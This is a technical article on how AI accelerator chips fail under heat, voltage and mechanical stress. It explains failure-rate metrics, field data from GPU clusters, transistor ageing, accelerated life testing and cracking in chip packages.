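# Reliability of AI accelerator chips under thermal, electromagnetic and mechanical stress

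## How AI chips fail and how failure rates are stated

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The term covers the graphics processing units (GPUs) and tensor processing units (TPUs) in data centres and the smaller neural processors in cars, robots and phones. Like all electronics, these chips wear out, crack and pick up interference, and some compute wrong results without reporting an error. Engineers usually express how often this happens as a single failure rate. This number is easy to misread because it depends on what they count as a failure and on the assumption that the rate stays constant over a chip's life.

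How much a given failure rate matters depends on where the chip is used. A large training job runs thousands of accelerators in sync, so one failed chip can force the whole job to restart. A vehicle has far fewer chips but exposes them to harsher conditions. *Reliability of GPUs in Autonomous Vehicle Operations* (Wyrwas, 2016) contrasts office computers, which sit still at a controlled temperature for three to five years, with vehicle systems, which must last seven to fourteen years through temperature extremes and daily warming and cooling, even when nobody is driving.

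### The parts of an accelerator and what damages them

The compute die is the piece of silicon containing the arithmetic units. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a production data-centre GPU in which each processing block has its own arithmetic pipelines, scheduler and small cache, and an on-chip network links the blocks to a larger shared cache and the main memory. The caches are static memory, which holds each bit in a small loop of transistors. The main memory is high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory dies beside the compute die and stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. A package of substrate, solder, filler and lid holds the dies, connects them to the circuit board and carries their heat away. Voltage regulators on the board step the server's power supply down to the roughly one volt the die needs. In a phone,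 the neural processor usually shares a die with the main processor and has no fan.

Steady heat acts mostly on the dies, where it speeds up slow chemical and diffusion processes such as electromigration, in which current gradually moves metal ions along a thin wire until the wire breaks. According to NIST's handbook *Assessing Product Reliability*, high temperature and high current density both accelerate electromigration. Temperature changes damage the package because silicon, solder and substrate expand by different amounts, so repeated heating and cooling strains the joints between them until cracks grow. Vibration and shock also stress these joints, as well as connectors and heavy coolers.

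Electrical disturbances enter through the pins and the power lines. A dip in the supply voltage slows the transistors, so a signal can arrive too late and cause the circuit to store the wrong value. An electrostatic discharge can permanently puncture a thin insulating layer. A single particle of radiation deposits charge in the silicon and may flip a bit in a cache or a register, usually without lasting damage.

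Some stresses have measurable effects in service well before anything breaks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that during the 2024 training run of Meta's Llama 3 language model, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day because higher midday temperatures affected how the GPUs set their voltage and clock speed. When tens of thousands of GPUs paused or resumed together, the data centre's power draw changed suddenly by tens of megawatts.

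### From fault to failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, a scheme from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault is a physical defect or disturbance, an error is the wrong internal value it causes, and a failure is the wrong service that the user sees. For example, a cracked wire inside a multiplier is a fault, which stays dormant until the chip multiplies two numbers whose product needs that wire. The wrong product is then an error. If the program overwrites the product before using it, or a second copy of the data masks it, no failure follows.

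The chain continues upward, since a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. A GPU that stops responding has failed, but if the training job has spare GPUs, this may be only a fault that the job survives. A failure count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the level at which failures were counted, such as the GPU or the whole job.

Faults also differ in how long they last. A permanent fault remains, an intermittent fault comes and goes on the same defective chip, often with temperature, voltage or load, and a transient fault, such as one caused by a particle strike, affects a healthy chip once. Replacing the chip fixes permanent and intermittent faults but does not help with transient ones. Sources use these labels differently. Avižienis et al. group transient physical faults under "intermittent", and Meta (2025), describing its own fleet, lists load-dependent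 faults such as thermal runaway under "transient errors", although many of these recur on the same device.

Tung and colleagues classify the outcomes of faults using categories from the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware. A fault is benign, or masked, if the program's output is still correct. It is corrected if a protection such as an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data, detects and repairs the damage. A detected unrecoverable error is one that the hardware detects but cannot repair, so the work stops. Silent data corruption is a wrong output with no hardware indication of an error. The researchers add the hang, which in their simulations is a run that takes more than twice its normal time.

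A crash wastes time, but the operator knows it has happened. Silent corruption can go unnoticed and spread into everything computed afterwards. The usual protections don't fully prevent it, because ECC covers caches and memory but much of the arithmetic and control logic has no similar protection.

### The bathtub curve

The failure rate of a large population of parts, plotted against age, tends to follow a curve shaped like the cross-section of a bathtub. The rate starts high and falls as units with manufacturing defects fail, a period that typically lasts from several weeks to a few months, according to NIST. The rate then stays roughly flat for a long period, in which IEEE's *Failure Rate* attributes failures to external stresses and unanticipated events. Finally, the rate climbs as fatigue, corrosion and other degradation accumulate.

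*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) writes the curve as a sum. With lightly simplified symbols, the failure rate at age *a* is

h(a) = h₀ + h₁ e^(−a/τ) + h₂ (a/η)^(β−1)

The constant h₀ is the rate of random failures. The second term is the excess of early failures, which decays over a time τ. The third is wear-out, which increases with age when the shape parameter β exceeds 1, on a timescale set by η. When operators install all of a cluster's hardware at once, every part reaches the rising end of the curve together, so repairs surge.

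The bathtub curve is mainly illustrative. Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* notes that manufacturers rarely have enough short-term and long-term failure data to fit it to an actual product. Data on late-life failures are especially scarce for accelerators, because operators often replace them within a few years.

### FIT, MTBE and the constant rate

Chip makers usually state reliability in FIT, short for "failures in time": the number of failures per billion device-hours. Device-hours are the number of devices multiplied by the hours each one ran. Operators of large systems more often quote the mean time between errors (MTBE), which is the same fraction turned upside down:

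FIT = events ÷ device-hours × 1,000,000,000

MTBE for one device = device-hours ÷ events = 1,000,000,000 ÷ FIT

A chip rated at 1,000 FIT has an MTBE of a million hours, or about 114 years. This means that about 0.9% of such chips will fail in any one year while they are on the flat part of the curve, not that a chip is expected to last 114 years.

Predicting failures from a failure rate, λ, assumes that the rate is constant. The probability that a device survives for a time *t* is then e^(−λt), and the mean time to failure is 1/λ, by which time about 63% of devices will have failed. If the devices also fail independently, their rates add up, so the MTBE of a system of *N* devices is that of one device divided by *N*.

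Even tiny failure rates matter in large clusters. Hoffman and Smith (2026) write in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that above 10,000 GPUs "a 0.01% failure rate is a daily guarantee". If that rate is per day, it equals about 4,200 FIT and gives an average of one failure a day among 10,000 GPUs. "Guarantee" is a little strong, because random failures at that average would still leave about 37% of days with none.

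### A worked example: Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions over 54 days on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unplanned. Meta attributed 148 of the unplanned interruptions to faulty GPUs. The period amounts to about 21.2 million GPU-hours (16,384 GPUs × 1,296 hours), so the rate of interruptions attributed to faulty GPUs was roughly 7,000 per billion GPU-hours.

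Other choices of what to count give quite different rates from the same table:

| Events counted | Number | Per billion GPU-hours | Mean time between events for the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Faulty GPU" only | 148 | about 7,000 | 8.8 hours |
| All GPU categories, including memory | 268 | about 12,600 | 4.8 hours |
| All unplanned interruptions | 419 | about 19,700 | 3.1 hours |

(The paper prints 30.1% as the share of faulty GPUs, but 148 of 419 is 35.3%. The slip carries over into its total for all GPU issues, which should be 64% and not 58.7%.)

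None of these figures is the FIT rate of an H100, because they are based on interruptions, meaning stops in the job. Many stops had nothing to do with a broken chip, including 54 from software bugs, 35 from network switches and cables, and 32 from unplanned host maintenance. One defective GPU can also cause several interruptions before somebody removes it. The table can undercount failures too, because a GPU that computes wrong values without stopping the job may never appear in it. Meta attributed only six interruptions to silent corruption, all of them cases that somebody had noticed.

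A more formal objection is that NIST reserves the term "failure rate" for parts that leave the population when they fail, and uses "repair rate" for systems that people fix and restart. Training clusters are fixed and restarted, so "repair rate" is the term that applies to them.

The precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures and hardly at all on the number of chips. If the failures were independent, the standard error would be about 8% of the estimated rate for the 148 failures and about 40% for the six cases of silent corruption.

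Failure rates stated per job can also mislead, because they depend on how many GPUs the job uses. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes Meta's mean times to failure as 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3. The smaller job ran longer between failures, but it failed more than five times as often per GPU-hour. The 2.7-hour figure also roughly matches the average obtained by counting all 466 interruptions, including planned ones.

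### When the constant rate breaks down

The assumption holds best for random external events, such as particle strikes. It is much weaker for defects and wear, and field records contradict it in several ways.

Chips in the same machine can fail at different rates, so an average rate may describe few of them. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 18,688 GPUs, which went through three rounds of rework, two on the mechanical assembly and one on the circuit boards. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation and found that reliability depended on how well the cooling carried heat away from each position. *SSH-Net* (2026) reanalysed the Titan data, using 19,319 GPUs and looking at the first failure of each. Of these GPUs, 3,093 had suffered a double-bit error, which ECC detects but cannot correct, and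 1,127 had lost the connection to their host processor. For both kinds of failure, GPUs in the top cage of a cabinet survived less well than those in the bottom cage. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) also reports a difference between batches, with many more recorded failures among Titan's older GPUs than its newer ones.

Failures also tend to recur on the same machines, so they are not independent. *Cycles, Cells and Platters* (Nightingale, Douceur and Orgovan) found, in records from a million consumer PCs, that a machine that had crashed once from a hardware fault was up to a hundred times more likely to crash again. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in a newer record from a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. In that job, 37 interruptions from numerical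 errors or silent corruption were traced to seven servers, so they are statistically closer to seven events than to 37.

Failure rates change as chips age, and early measurements cannot show how. Meta mentions devices that fail computational checks only after months of use, and *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), a study of ByteDance's training clusters, finds that silent corruption often starts later because of ageing.

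Operators also affect the failure rate. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with about 3.8 for the Llama 3 run at eight GPUs per server. Faulty GPU compute, once the top cause, had fallen to 7.4% of interruptions, which they credit to fixes for specific failure modes and aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs. High-bandwidth memory had become the top cause, at 22.9%. But on the Delta supercomputer, Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found GPU memory over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware. The two results need not conflict, because the machines differ and a logged error is not the same as an interrupted job.

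Extrapolating failure rates to larger systems is therefore unreliable. Scaling the rate from the 32,000-GPU job in proportion to size predicts an interruption about every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, but Salpekar and colleagues give one failure every 18 minutes at that size. A cluster that spans several buildings has more network components that can fail, which may explain part of the gap.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

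Good chips fail too rarely in normal use for manufacturers to measure their lifetime directly. Accelerated life tests therefore raise temperature, voltage and current to measure how quickly a particular wear mechanism makes a chip fail. Estimating lifetime in normal use from these results requires a model. Temperature-cycling, vibration and drop tests measure how much mechanical strain a package tolerates before part of it cracks. Other tests apply electromagnetic interference, electrostatic discharge and supply noise to find the level that disrupts or destroys a circuit, and particle-beam tests measure how readily radiation does the same.

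Fault simulations estimate how likely a fault is to cause a crash, cause a silent error or have no effect, but they don't measure how often faults arise. Data-centre logs show how often detected faults occur, though the recorded cause is often a technician's best guess. Records from cars, robots and phones provide similar evidence for rougher conditions. Safeguards such as self-test circuits, sensors and run-time checks have to be evaluated using chips with known defects or deliberately injected errors, because otherwise nobody can count what the safeguards missed.

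## Accelerated life tests with heat, voltage and current

Accelerated life tests produce years of wear in weeks. The acceleration factor is the number of hours of normal use that cause as much wear as one hour of testing. Each wear mechanism responds differently to heat and voltage, so the factor's accuracy depends on how well the engineer knows what wears out.

### How silicon wears

In electromigration, the electrons flowing through a metal wire collide with its atoms and push them along. According to the memory maker Kioxia's *Reliability Handbook* (2025), the atoms leave a void at one end of the wire and pile up at the other. The damage starts where more atoms leave a spot than arrive, for example where the temperature or the size of the metal grains changes. A void can eventually cut the wire, and a pile-up can short-circuit it to a neighbouring wire. Modern chips use copper wires, which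 in Kioxia's comparison lasted about ten times as long as aluminium ones made to the same design rules.

Gate breakdown affects the transistors. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on a gate controls the current through a channel underneath. An insulating film, often only a few nanometres thick, separates the gate from the channel. A voltage too low to puncture this film at once still damages it over time. Leakage through the film gradually increases and sometimes jumps in a "soft" breakdown, which leaves part of the insulation working. The film may eventually suffer a hard breakdown, when it stops insulating altogether.

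Long before that, a transistor's threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which it switches on, can drift upwards. Bias temperature instability causes this drift while a transistor is held on, and it affects p-type transistors most. In these, positive charges gather under the gate and break weak bonds between silicon and hydrogen, and the broken bonds then trap charge. Part of the drift fades once the voltage is removed. Hot-carrier injection also causes drift, but it happens while a transistor is switching. A strong electric field near one end of the channel accelerates some charges enough that they enter the insulation and stay there.

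Drift does harm by slowing the circuit. Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, use the approximation

transistor delay ∝ 1 / [μ (V_dd − V_th)]

where V_dd is the supply voltage, V_th is the threshold voltage and μ is the mobility, a measure of how easily charges move through the channel. The delay of a path through the circuit is the sum of the delays along it. If this sum exceeds the clock period, the register at the end of the path stores its value before the right answer has arrived. No part has broken, but the result is wrong.

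Suppose the threshold starts at 0.30 V and rises by 50 mV, the drift that Sarmadi and colleagues give for about ten years of use. The formula then gives an 11% increase in delay at a supply of 0.8 V and a 20% increase at 0.6 V, so the same drift slows a chip more when it lowers its voltage to save power. Drift also builds up faster at high voltage, so a chip that runs a heavy workload at high voltage and then drops to a low one can start making timing errors within hours. Sarmadi and colleagues call this short-term ageing.

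### Where heat and work concentrate

Wear depends on the temperature of the individual transistor, called the junction temperature, which can differ a good deal from the chip's average. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026) discusses a phone chip whose neural processor is one of the hot blocks, and explains that a chip fails when a junction passes its limit, whatever the total power. In data-centre accelerators, the hottest part is usually the compute die. In the thermal simulations in *Space-CIM* (2026), the GPU core has the highest power density and heats the high-bandwidth memory next to it, which has a lower safe limit (85 °C, against 95 °C for the GPU).

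*Thermal Analysis of 3D GPU-Memory Architectures with Boron Nitride Interposer* (2025) simulated vertical stacks of memory and GPU layers. The hot spot usually stayed in the GPU layer, but rearranging the memory lowered the hot spot's temperature by more than 10 °C. That difference has a large effect on wear, since near 85 °C an extra 10 °C roughly halves the electromigration life of a copper wire.

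The workload also affects aging, because the values a circuit handles determine which transistors stay on and which switch. Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Building Reliable Arithmetic Multipliers Under NBTI Aging and Process Variations*, simulated an adder and a multiplier and compared how long their p-type transistors spent under stress. The stress was nearly uniform in the adder but very uneven in the multiplier, the circuit that neural networks use most. Many accelerators arrange their multipliers in a systolic array, a grid of units that pass data to their neighbours, and uneven use of this grid adds to the imbalance.

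Heidary and Joardar propose flipping the signs of both inputs for selected multiplications. The product stays the same, since A × B = (−A) × (−B), but the stress moves to other transistors. In simulation, this extended lifetime by up to 75%. However, they define end of life as the moment when any one transistor's current falls to half its original value, and that transistor may not be on a path that limits the clock. The 75% therefore does not measure how much later the first wrong product appears.

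Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators*, found that stress was more even on the slowest paths of a simulated systolic array. Using input traces from a neural network, they calculated that most cells on a representative slow path were under stress 40–60% of the time. The two findings are compatible because a path's delay is the sum of many transistors' delays, which evens out their differences, whereas Heidary and Joardar looked for the single worst transistor.

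### The Arrhenius factor and Black's equation

Many wear processes need a certain amount of energy to get going, and heat supplies it. The Arrhenius model turns this into an acceleration factor:

AF = exp[(E_a / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

E_a is the activation energy, the size of the energy barrier, in electronvolts (eV). The Boltzmann constant k is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin. T_use and T_test are the junction temperatures in use and in the test, in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). The higher the activation energy, the more the test temperature speeds up wear.

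For electromigration, engineers combine this with the effect of current in Black's equation:

TTF = A × J⁻ⁿ × exp[E_a / (kT)]

TTF is the time to failure, J is the current density (current divided by the wire's cross-sectional area), n is an exponent found by experiment, T is the wire's temperature in kelvin, and A is a constant that depends on the wire's material and shape. JEITA's *EDR-4704A*, a guide to accelerated tests from Japan's electronics industry association, gives activation energies of 0.8–1.0 eV and an exponent of 1–2 for copper. At 0.9 eV, raising the temperature from 85 to 105 °C divides electromigration life by about 4.7. Doubling the current density divides it by two to four, depending on n.

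To predict lifetime in normal use, the engineer multiplies the lifetime measured in the test by (J_test / J_use)ⁿ and by the Arrhenius factor, as *Test Data Analysis and Lifetime Extrapolation* sets out. The constant A cancels, but errors in the other parameters affect the prediction more when test conditions are further from normal use. If a wire is tested at 300 °C and used at 105 °C, the Arrhenius factor is about 4,200 for an activation energy of 0.8 eV and about 34,000 for 1.0 eV. Both activation energies are within JEITA's range for copper, but the predicted lifetimes differ by a factor of eight.

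Other mechanisms have much wider ranges. The table applies JEITA's activation energies to a common test temperature of 125 °C, counting the effect of heat alone:

| Mechanism | Activation energy (eV) | Acceleration factor for use at 55 °C | Acceleration factor for use at 85 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromigration in copper | 0.8 to 1.0 | 145 to 500 | 14 to 26 |
| Gate breakdown | 0.3 to 1.1 | 6 to 930 | 2.7 to 36 |
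| Bias temperature instability (p-type) | 0.4 to 1.1 | 12 to 930 | 3.7 to 36 |
| Hot carriers (n-type) | −0.1 to −0.2 | 0.5 to 0.3 | 0.7 to 0.5 |

Hot-carrier damage has a negative activation energy, meaning that it gets worse in the cold and a hot test slows it down. The activation energies reported for bias temperature instability vary partly because studies differ and partly because the value can be defined in two ways. JEITA warns that an activation energy based on the time needed to reach a given drift is four to five times as high as one based on the size of the drift, so using the wrong one in the formula causes a large error.

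Raising the voltage also speeds up wear, especially gate breakdown, but experts disagree on how breakdown time depends on voltage or electric field. Kioxia lists four models and says that none is established as authoritative. The models can fit the same high-voltage data and still predict different lifetimes at operating voltage. For example, JEITA notes that a model based on the inverse of the electric field predicts longer lifetimes than one based on the field itself.

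### The operating life test and burn-in

The standard test of a finished chip is the high-temperature operating life test. *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018), also known as JESD47, is a baseline for commercial and industrial parts from JEDEC, the chip industry's main standards body. It may not suit extreme settings such as a car's engine bay, and JEDEC issued a newer revision in December 2022. Under the 2018 version, the manufacturer runs 77 chips from each of three production lots for 1,000 hours at a junction temperature of at least 125 °C and at least the maximum rated supply voltage. To pass, all 231 chips must still meet their specification afterwards.

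Two related tests cover failures that this test tends to miss. The early-life test lasts only 48 to 168 hours but uses many more chips, because defects that cause early failures are rare. To show with 60% confidence that no more than 1,000 chips per million fail early, a manufacturer must test 916 chips without a failure. For a limit of 100 per million, it must test 9,163. The low-temperature test runs 32 chips for 1,000 hours at their maximum clock frequency to look for hot-carrier damage. JEDEC also expects manufacturers to have separate wear data for each new fabrication process, covering electromigration, gate breakdown, hot carriers and bias temperature instability, but they need not repeat this work for every new chip.

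Manufacturers use similar stress in burn-in, running chips hot before shipping them so that the weak ones fail in the factory. In a worked example from JEITA, chips screened only by short electrical tests had an average failure rate of 5,000 FIT over their first 1,000 hours of use. After eight hours of burn-in at 125 °C, the rate was 14 FIT. The calculation treats those eight hours as about 70,000 hours of use, an acceleration factor of nearly 8,800. With JEITA's activation energy of 0.6 eV, heat accounts for a factor of only about 42, so most of the acceleration presumably comes from raised voltage. The example assumes chips that run at 5 V, so its numbers don't apply to accelerators that run at about 1 V.

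Makers of AI chips use these tests too. Paul describes how Microsoft qualifies its Cobalt processors and Maia accelerators, in a programme that includes the operating life test and also covers electrostatic discharge and radiation-induced errors. Paul argues for choosing tests that match the demands of AI data centres.

### What 231 surviving chips can prove

A test without failures doesn't show a failure rate of zero, but it does make high rates unlikely. If the rate is constant at λ, the chance of seeing no failure in D device-hours is e^(−λD). Setting this chance to 40% gives the upper bound at 60% confidence:

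λ_max = −ln(1 − 0.60) / D = 0.916 / D

Here D is the number of chips multiplied by the test hours and the acceleration factor. Texas Instruments (2024) gives the general formula for tests in which some chips fail. It replaces 0.916 with half of a chi-squared value, which can be found in standard statistical tables.

JEDEC calculates an acceleration factor of 78.6 for a test at 125 °C and use at 55 °C, assuming an activation energy of 0.7 eV. With that factor, testing the 231 chips is equivalent to about 18 million device-hours of use, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 50 FIT. For the same chips and test, assuming use at 85 °C, a more realistic temperature for a busy accelerator, lowers the factor to 9.8 and raises the bound to about 400 FIT.

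| Use temperature | Activation energy | What 1,000 test hours stand for | Upper bound, 60% confidence | Upper bound, 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 °C | 0.7 eV | 9 years | 50 FIT | 130 FIT |
| 85 °C | 0.7 eV | 13 months | 400 FIT | 1,000 FIT |
| 55 °C | 0.4 eV | 1.4 years | 330 FIT | 830 FIT |
| 85 °C | 0.4 eV | 5 months | 1,100 FIT | 2,700 FIT |

Sixty per cent is a low level of confidence. A product whose true failure rate was exactly at the bound would still pass the test four times out of ten. Because the figure is an upper bound, the true rate may also be far lower. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* cautions that small samples produce artificially high FIT figures. A chip rated at 400 FIT is therefore not necessarily worse than one rated at 50, since its maker may have tested fewer chips or assumed a higher operating temperature.

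Testing more chips lowers the upper bound on the failure rate only in proportion to the sample size. AMD's *Device Reliability Report* (2025) bases its failure rates for each fabrication plant on about a million device-hours at 125 °C where the data exist, over four times the standard test. With no failures, that would give a bound of about 94 FIT at 85 °C. Lowering the bound to 10 FIT would take roughly 9,400 chips tested for 1,000 hours. JEDEC allows a sample one-third the normal size for a single, unusually expensive component, which would raise the bound at 85 °C to about 1,200 FIT.

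The third column of the table is arguably more important than the bounds, because wear-out failures begin late and the test can rule them out only for the period of use it represents. JEDEC warns that passing does not necessarily demonstrate the required lifetime, and that failure-rate projections usually need larger samples. JEITA is less concerned, and says in its guide that stress tests typically cover several times to several hundred times the period of use, so running them longer would add little. That may be true of a chip that runs at 55 °C, but for an accelerator at 95 °C, 1,000 hours at 125 °C represent only about seven months of use, assuming an activation energy of 0.7 eV. Testing at a much higher temperature would cover a longer period, but JEITA also warns that excessive stress can trigger failures that never occur in use.

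The choice of 0.7 eV is also hard to defend for a whole chip. When a test produces failures, engineers can identify the mechanism behind each one and apply the matching acceleration factor, as in Renesas' *Calculation of Semiconductor Failure Rates*. When nothing fails, they have to assume an activation energy. JEDEC's *Failure Mechanisms and Models for Semiconductor Devices* (JEP122, 2016) lists values for such cases, but engineers cannot use it to determine which mechanism will cause a particular chip to fail. Texas Instruments partly avoids the problem on its newest processes by using design software to calculate failure rates for electromigration and gate breakdown from the chip's layout.

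The test can also miss rare defects. If one chip in a thousand has a defect that will surface under stress, a sample of 231 has a 79% chance of containing no such chip. A fleet of 10,000 would contain about ten, and they may include some of the GPUs that begin to miscalculate after months of service. The test also covers only the chip itself, so solder joints, which can crack as boards heat and cool, need separate tests.

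### From ageing to wrong answers

An operating life test gives a pass or fail result, which is little help in predicting how a slightly aged accelerator would affect a neural network. Several recent studies simulate this effect, starting with the drift of single transistors and ending with the accuracy of a model.

Sarmadi and colleagues simulated a circuit that implements a complete small neural network, with four layers that recognise handwritten digits. The circuit had 1.3 million logic cells in a 14-nanometre process. They expressed ageing as a level from 0% (new) to 100% (constant stress), calculated the delay of each type of cell at each level, and ran 500 images through the circuit. At 0.8 V, accuracy dropped by 30% at ageing level 30% and by up to 70% at level 35%. At 0.6 V, it dropped by 55% at level 20%. Accuracy drops so suddenly because the signals that arrive late tend to be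 the highest-order bits, where one wrong bit changes a number greatly, and because each layer passes its errors on to the next.

These figures describe a circuit with no safety margin, since the clock ran as fast as the new circuit allowed. Real designs include a guardband, which is extra time in each clock cycle to allow for ageing and other variation. When Sarmadi and colleagues lengthened the clock period at 0.8 V by 2.7%, from 0.185 to 0.190 nanoseconds, accuracy held until almost the end of life. They also recovered much of the loss by adding noise to the network during training, so that it learned to tolerate errors. With this training, a clock period of 0.187 nanoseconds was enough up to an ageing level of nearly 50%.

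If so little margin is enough, existing guardbands may be larger than necessary. In *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) compare a conventional analysis, which adds 15% to delays for ageing and 5% for manufacturing variation, with one that estimates each transistor's drift from the program it runs. For matrix multiplication, the detailed analysis allowed a clock of 989 MHz instead of 916 MHz. They also reduce timing errors by reordering the calculation to add mostly positive products first, because a running total that keeps crossing zero flips its sign bits and activates the slowest paths. On two image-recognition networks, this cut timing errors by a factor of 4.9 on average, and by a factor of 7.8 when they also grouped outputs with similar weights.

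Instead of relying on a fixed guardband, a chip can raise its supply voltage as it ages, but higher voltage causes faster ageing, which then calls for still higher voltage. Xie and colleagues simulated ten years of this for an array of 256 × 256 multipliers, raising the voltage by 10 mV whenever the slowest path became too slow for the clock. The supply voltage rose from 0.90 to 1.02 V, and the threshold voltage of the p-type transistors drifted by 105 mV, compared with 73 mV at a constant 0.90 V.

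Xie and colleagues propose to break this loop by tolerating some errors. They injected errors into the language model Llama 3 8B and measured how many errors each of nine types of matrix operation could tolerate before accuracy on a word-prediction test fell by more than 0.5%. Six of the nine never needed a voltage increase in ten simulated years. The most sensitive, the attention mechanism's output projection, still needed 1.01 V. Average power fell by 14%.

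That saving would probably be smaller in a real accelerator. It is an average over nine separate simulations, each with its own voltage history, whereas a real array usually runs all nine operations in turn on the same transistors. Unless the chip changes voltage between operations, all of them must run at the voltage the most sensitive one needs. The simulation also assumes an ambient temperature of 25 °C. If the transistors ran at 85 °C instead, the same drift would occur about 14 times sooner, even with the lowest of JEITA's activation energies for bias temperature instability.

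## Temperature-cycling, vibration and drop tests of chip packages

An operating life test holds a chip at a steady temperature, which puts little strain on its package. Manufacturers therefore also heat and cool packages repeatedly, shake them and drop them, often until a joint cracks. For temperature cycling, the acceleration factor is the number of cycles of normal use that one test cycle represents.

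### Why a package strains

Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree of warming. Organic substrates and circuit boards, which consist of resin, glass fibre and copper, expand by roughly 15. When a die and its substrate warm up together, the substrate's edges therefore move further than the die's, and the solder joints between them lean sideways. For a joint at distance L from the centre of the die, the shear strain is roughly

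γ ≈ L × Δα × ΔT / h

where Δα is the difference in expansion per degree, ΔT is the temperature change and h is the height of the joint. The corner joints suffer most because they are furthest from the centre.

A silicon module of 45 by 30 mm has corners 27 mm from its centre. If the module and its substrate both warm by 60 °C, the substrate moves about 20 micrometres further than the module at each corner. The solder bumps under such modules are usually less than 100 micrometres tall, so a free-standing corner bump would lean by at least a fifth of its height in every cycle and soon break.

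To prevent this, manufacturers fill the gap with underfill, an epoxy containing silica particles. The underfill glues the two surfaces together so the bumps can't lean freely. But the mismatch then bends the whole stack, as a bimetallic strip curls when heated. Engineers call this bending warpage and measure it as differences in height across the package.

A package that is flat at one temperature is usually not flat at another. The review *Recent Advances in Performance-Driven Multiscale Strategies for Epoxy-Based Underfill Materials* describes a model by Zhou and colleagues of a package cooling after its underfill has hardened. In the model, the warpage fell to zero during cooling, and by room temperature the package was bent the other way.

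### What cracks and what comes loose

Solder fails by fatigue. The common lead-free alloy SAC305 (96.5% tin, 3% silver and 0.5% copper) melts at about 217 °C, so even room temperature is about 60% of its melting point on the absolute scale. Metals this close to melting creep, or slowly deform under a constant load. Each temperature cycle adds some permanent deformation, until a crack starts and eventually crosses the joint. A partly cracked joint may lose contact only at certain temperatures, which causes an intermittent fault.

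A stronger solder can move the crack elsewhere. *Impact of BGA Solder Metallurgy on BLR Failure Modes in Flip-Chip Packaging* (Williamson and Suzuki, 2025) compared two lead-free alloys in packages for driver-assistance chips. One contained a little bismuth and had three times the tensile strength of the other. During temperature cycling, the weaker alloy cracked through the solder, as expected. With the stronger alloy, the crack began in the copper pad under the solder ball and ran into the substrate. Both alloys comfortably exceeded the required life, but a lifetime formula fitted to solder fatigue would not describe the cracked pads.

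Delamination is the separation of two bonded layers. Epoxy shrinks as it hardens, which leaves stress at its surfaces. Any moisture it has absorbed turns to steam when the package passes through a soldering oven. Where the underfill separates from the die, the nearby bumps lose support and crack sooner.

Damage can also occur inside the die. The insulation between its uppermost wires often has a low permittivity, which speeds up signals, but such materials tend to be porous and weak. As a package cools after soldering, the bumps pull on this insulation and can tear it, along with the wires it surrounds. A stiffer underfill protects the bumps better but passes more stress to the die.

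Warpage causes much of its damage during assembly. *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable Glass Interposer* (2025) lists cracked dies, deformed substrates and misalignment among the effects of warpage. A warped package may also lift some of its solder balls off the board and press others together.

Bending can also degrade the thermal interface, the layer of grease, graphite or soft metal that carries heat from the die to the lid or cooler. *Heterogeneous Integration Technology Drives the Evolution of Co-Packaged Optics* cites a test package with an indium interface that had a thermal resistance of 0.0108 °C per watt. At the test's 1,866 watts, the temperature drops by about 20 °C across the interface. If gaps raised the resistance by half, the die would run 10 °C hotter, enough to roughly halve the electromigration life of its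 wires, so a mechanical defect in the package may first appear as premature wear in the chip.

### Underfill, lids and larger packages

A study by the packaging company Siliconware, *Reliability Challenge of Underfills in Large-Size Heterogeneous Integration FO-MCM Packaging* (Hung, Chang and colleagues, 2025), shows how much the choice of underfill matters in a large AI package. The test packages measured 72.5 by 70 mm, and each held a 45 by 30 mm module with one processor chip and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The module's interposer, the layer that wires the chips to one another, was organic instead of silicon. The team tried three underfills between the chips and the interposer.

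Before any temperature cycling, the packages spent 192 hours in humid air at 30 °C and went through three rounds of heating to 245 °C, which imitates storage and soldering. The results were:

| Underfill | Simulated stress and warpage | Energy absorbed before breaking (relative) | Cracks after humidity and soldering heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| UF-01, in common use | Highest | 65 | From the underfill up the sides and top of the memory |
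| UF-02 | Lowest | 177 | From the memory's corner down into the underfill |
| UF-03, with added flexibilisers | Lower than UF-01 | 250 | None |

The simulation correctly predicted that UF-01 would do worst, but UF-02, which it ranked best, also cracked. Hung and colleagues conclude that an underfill must both keep stress low and stretch without breaking. Packages with UF-03 showed no cracks after 700 cycles between −55 and 125 °C, or after separate tests of 96 hours in hot, humid air and 1,000 hours at 150 °C. The team looked for cracks by cutting packages open and viewing them under an electron microscope, which reveals only the cracks that cross the cut.

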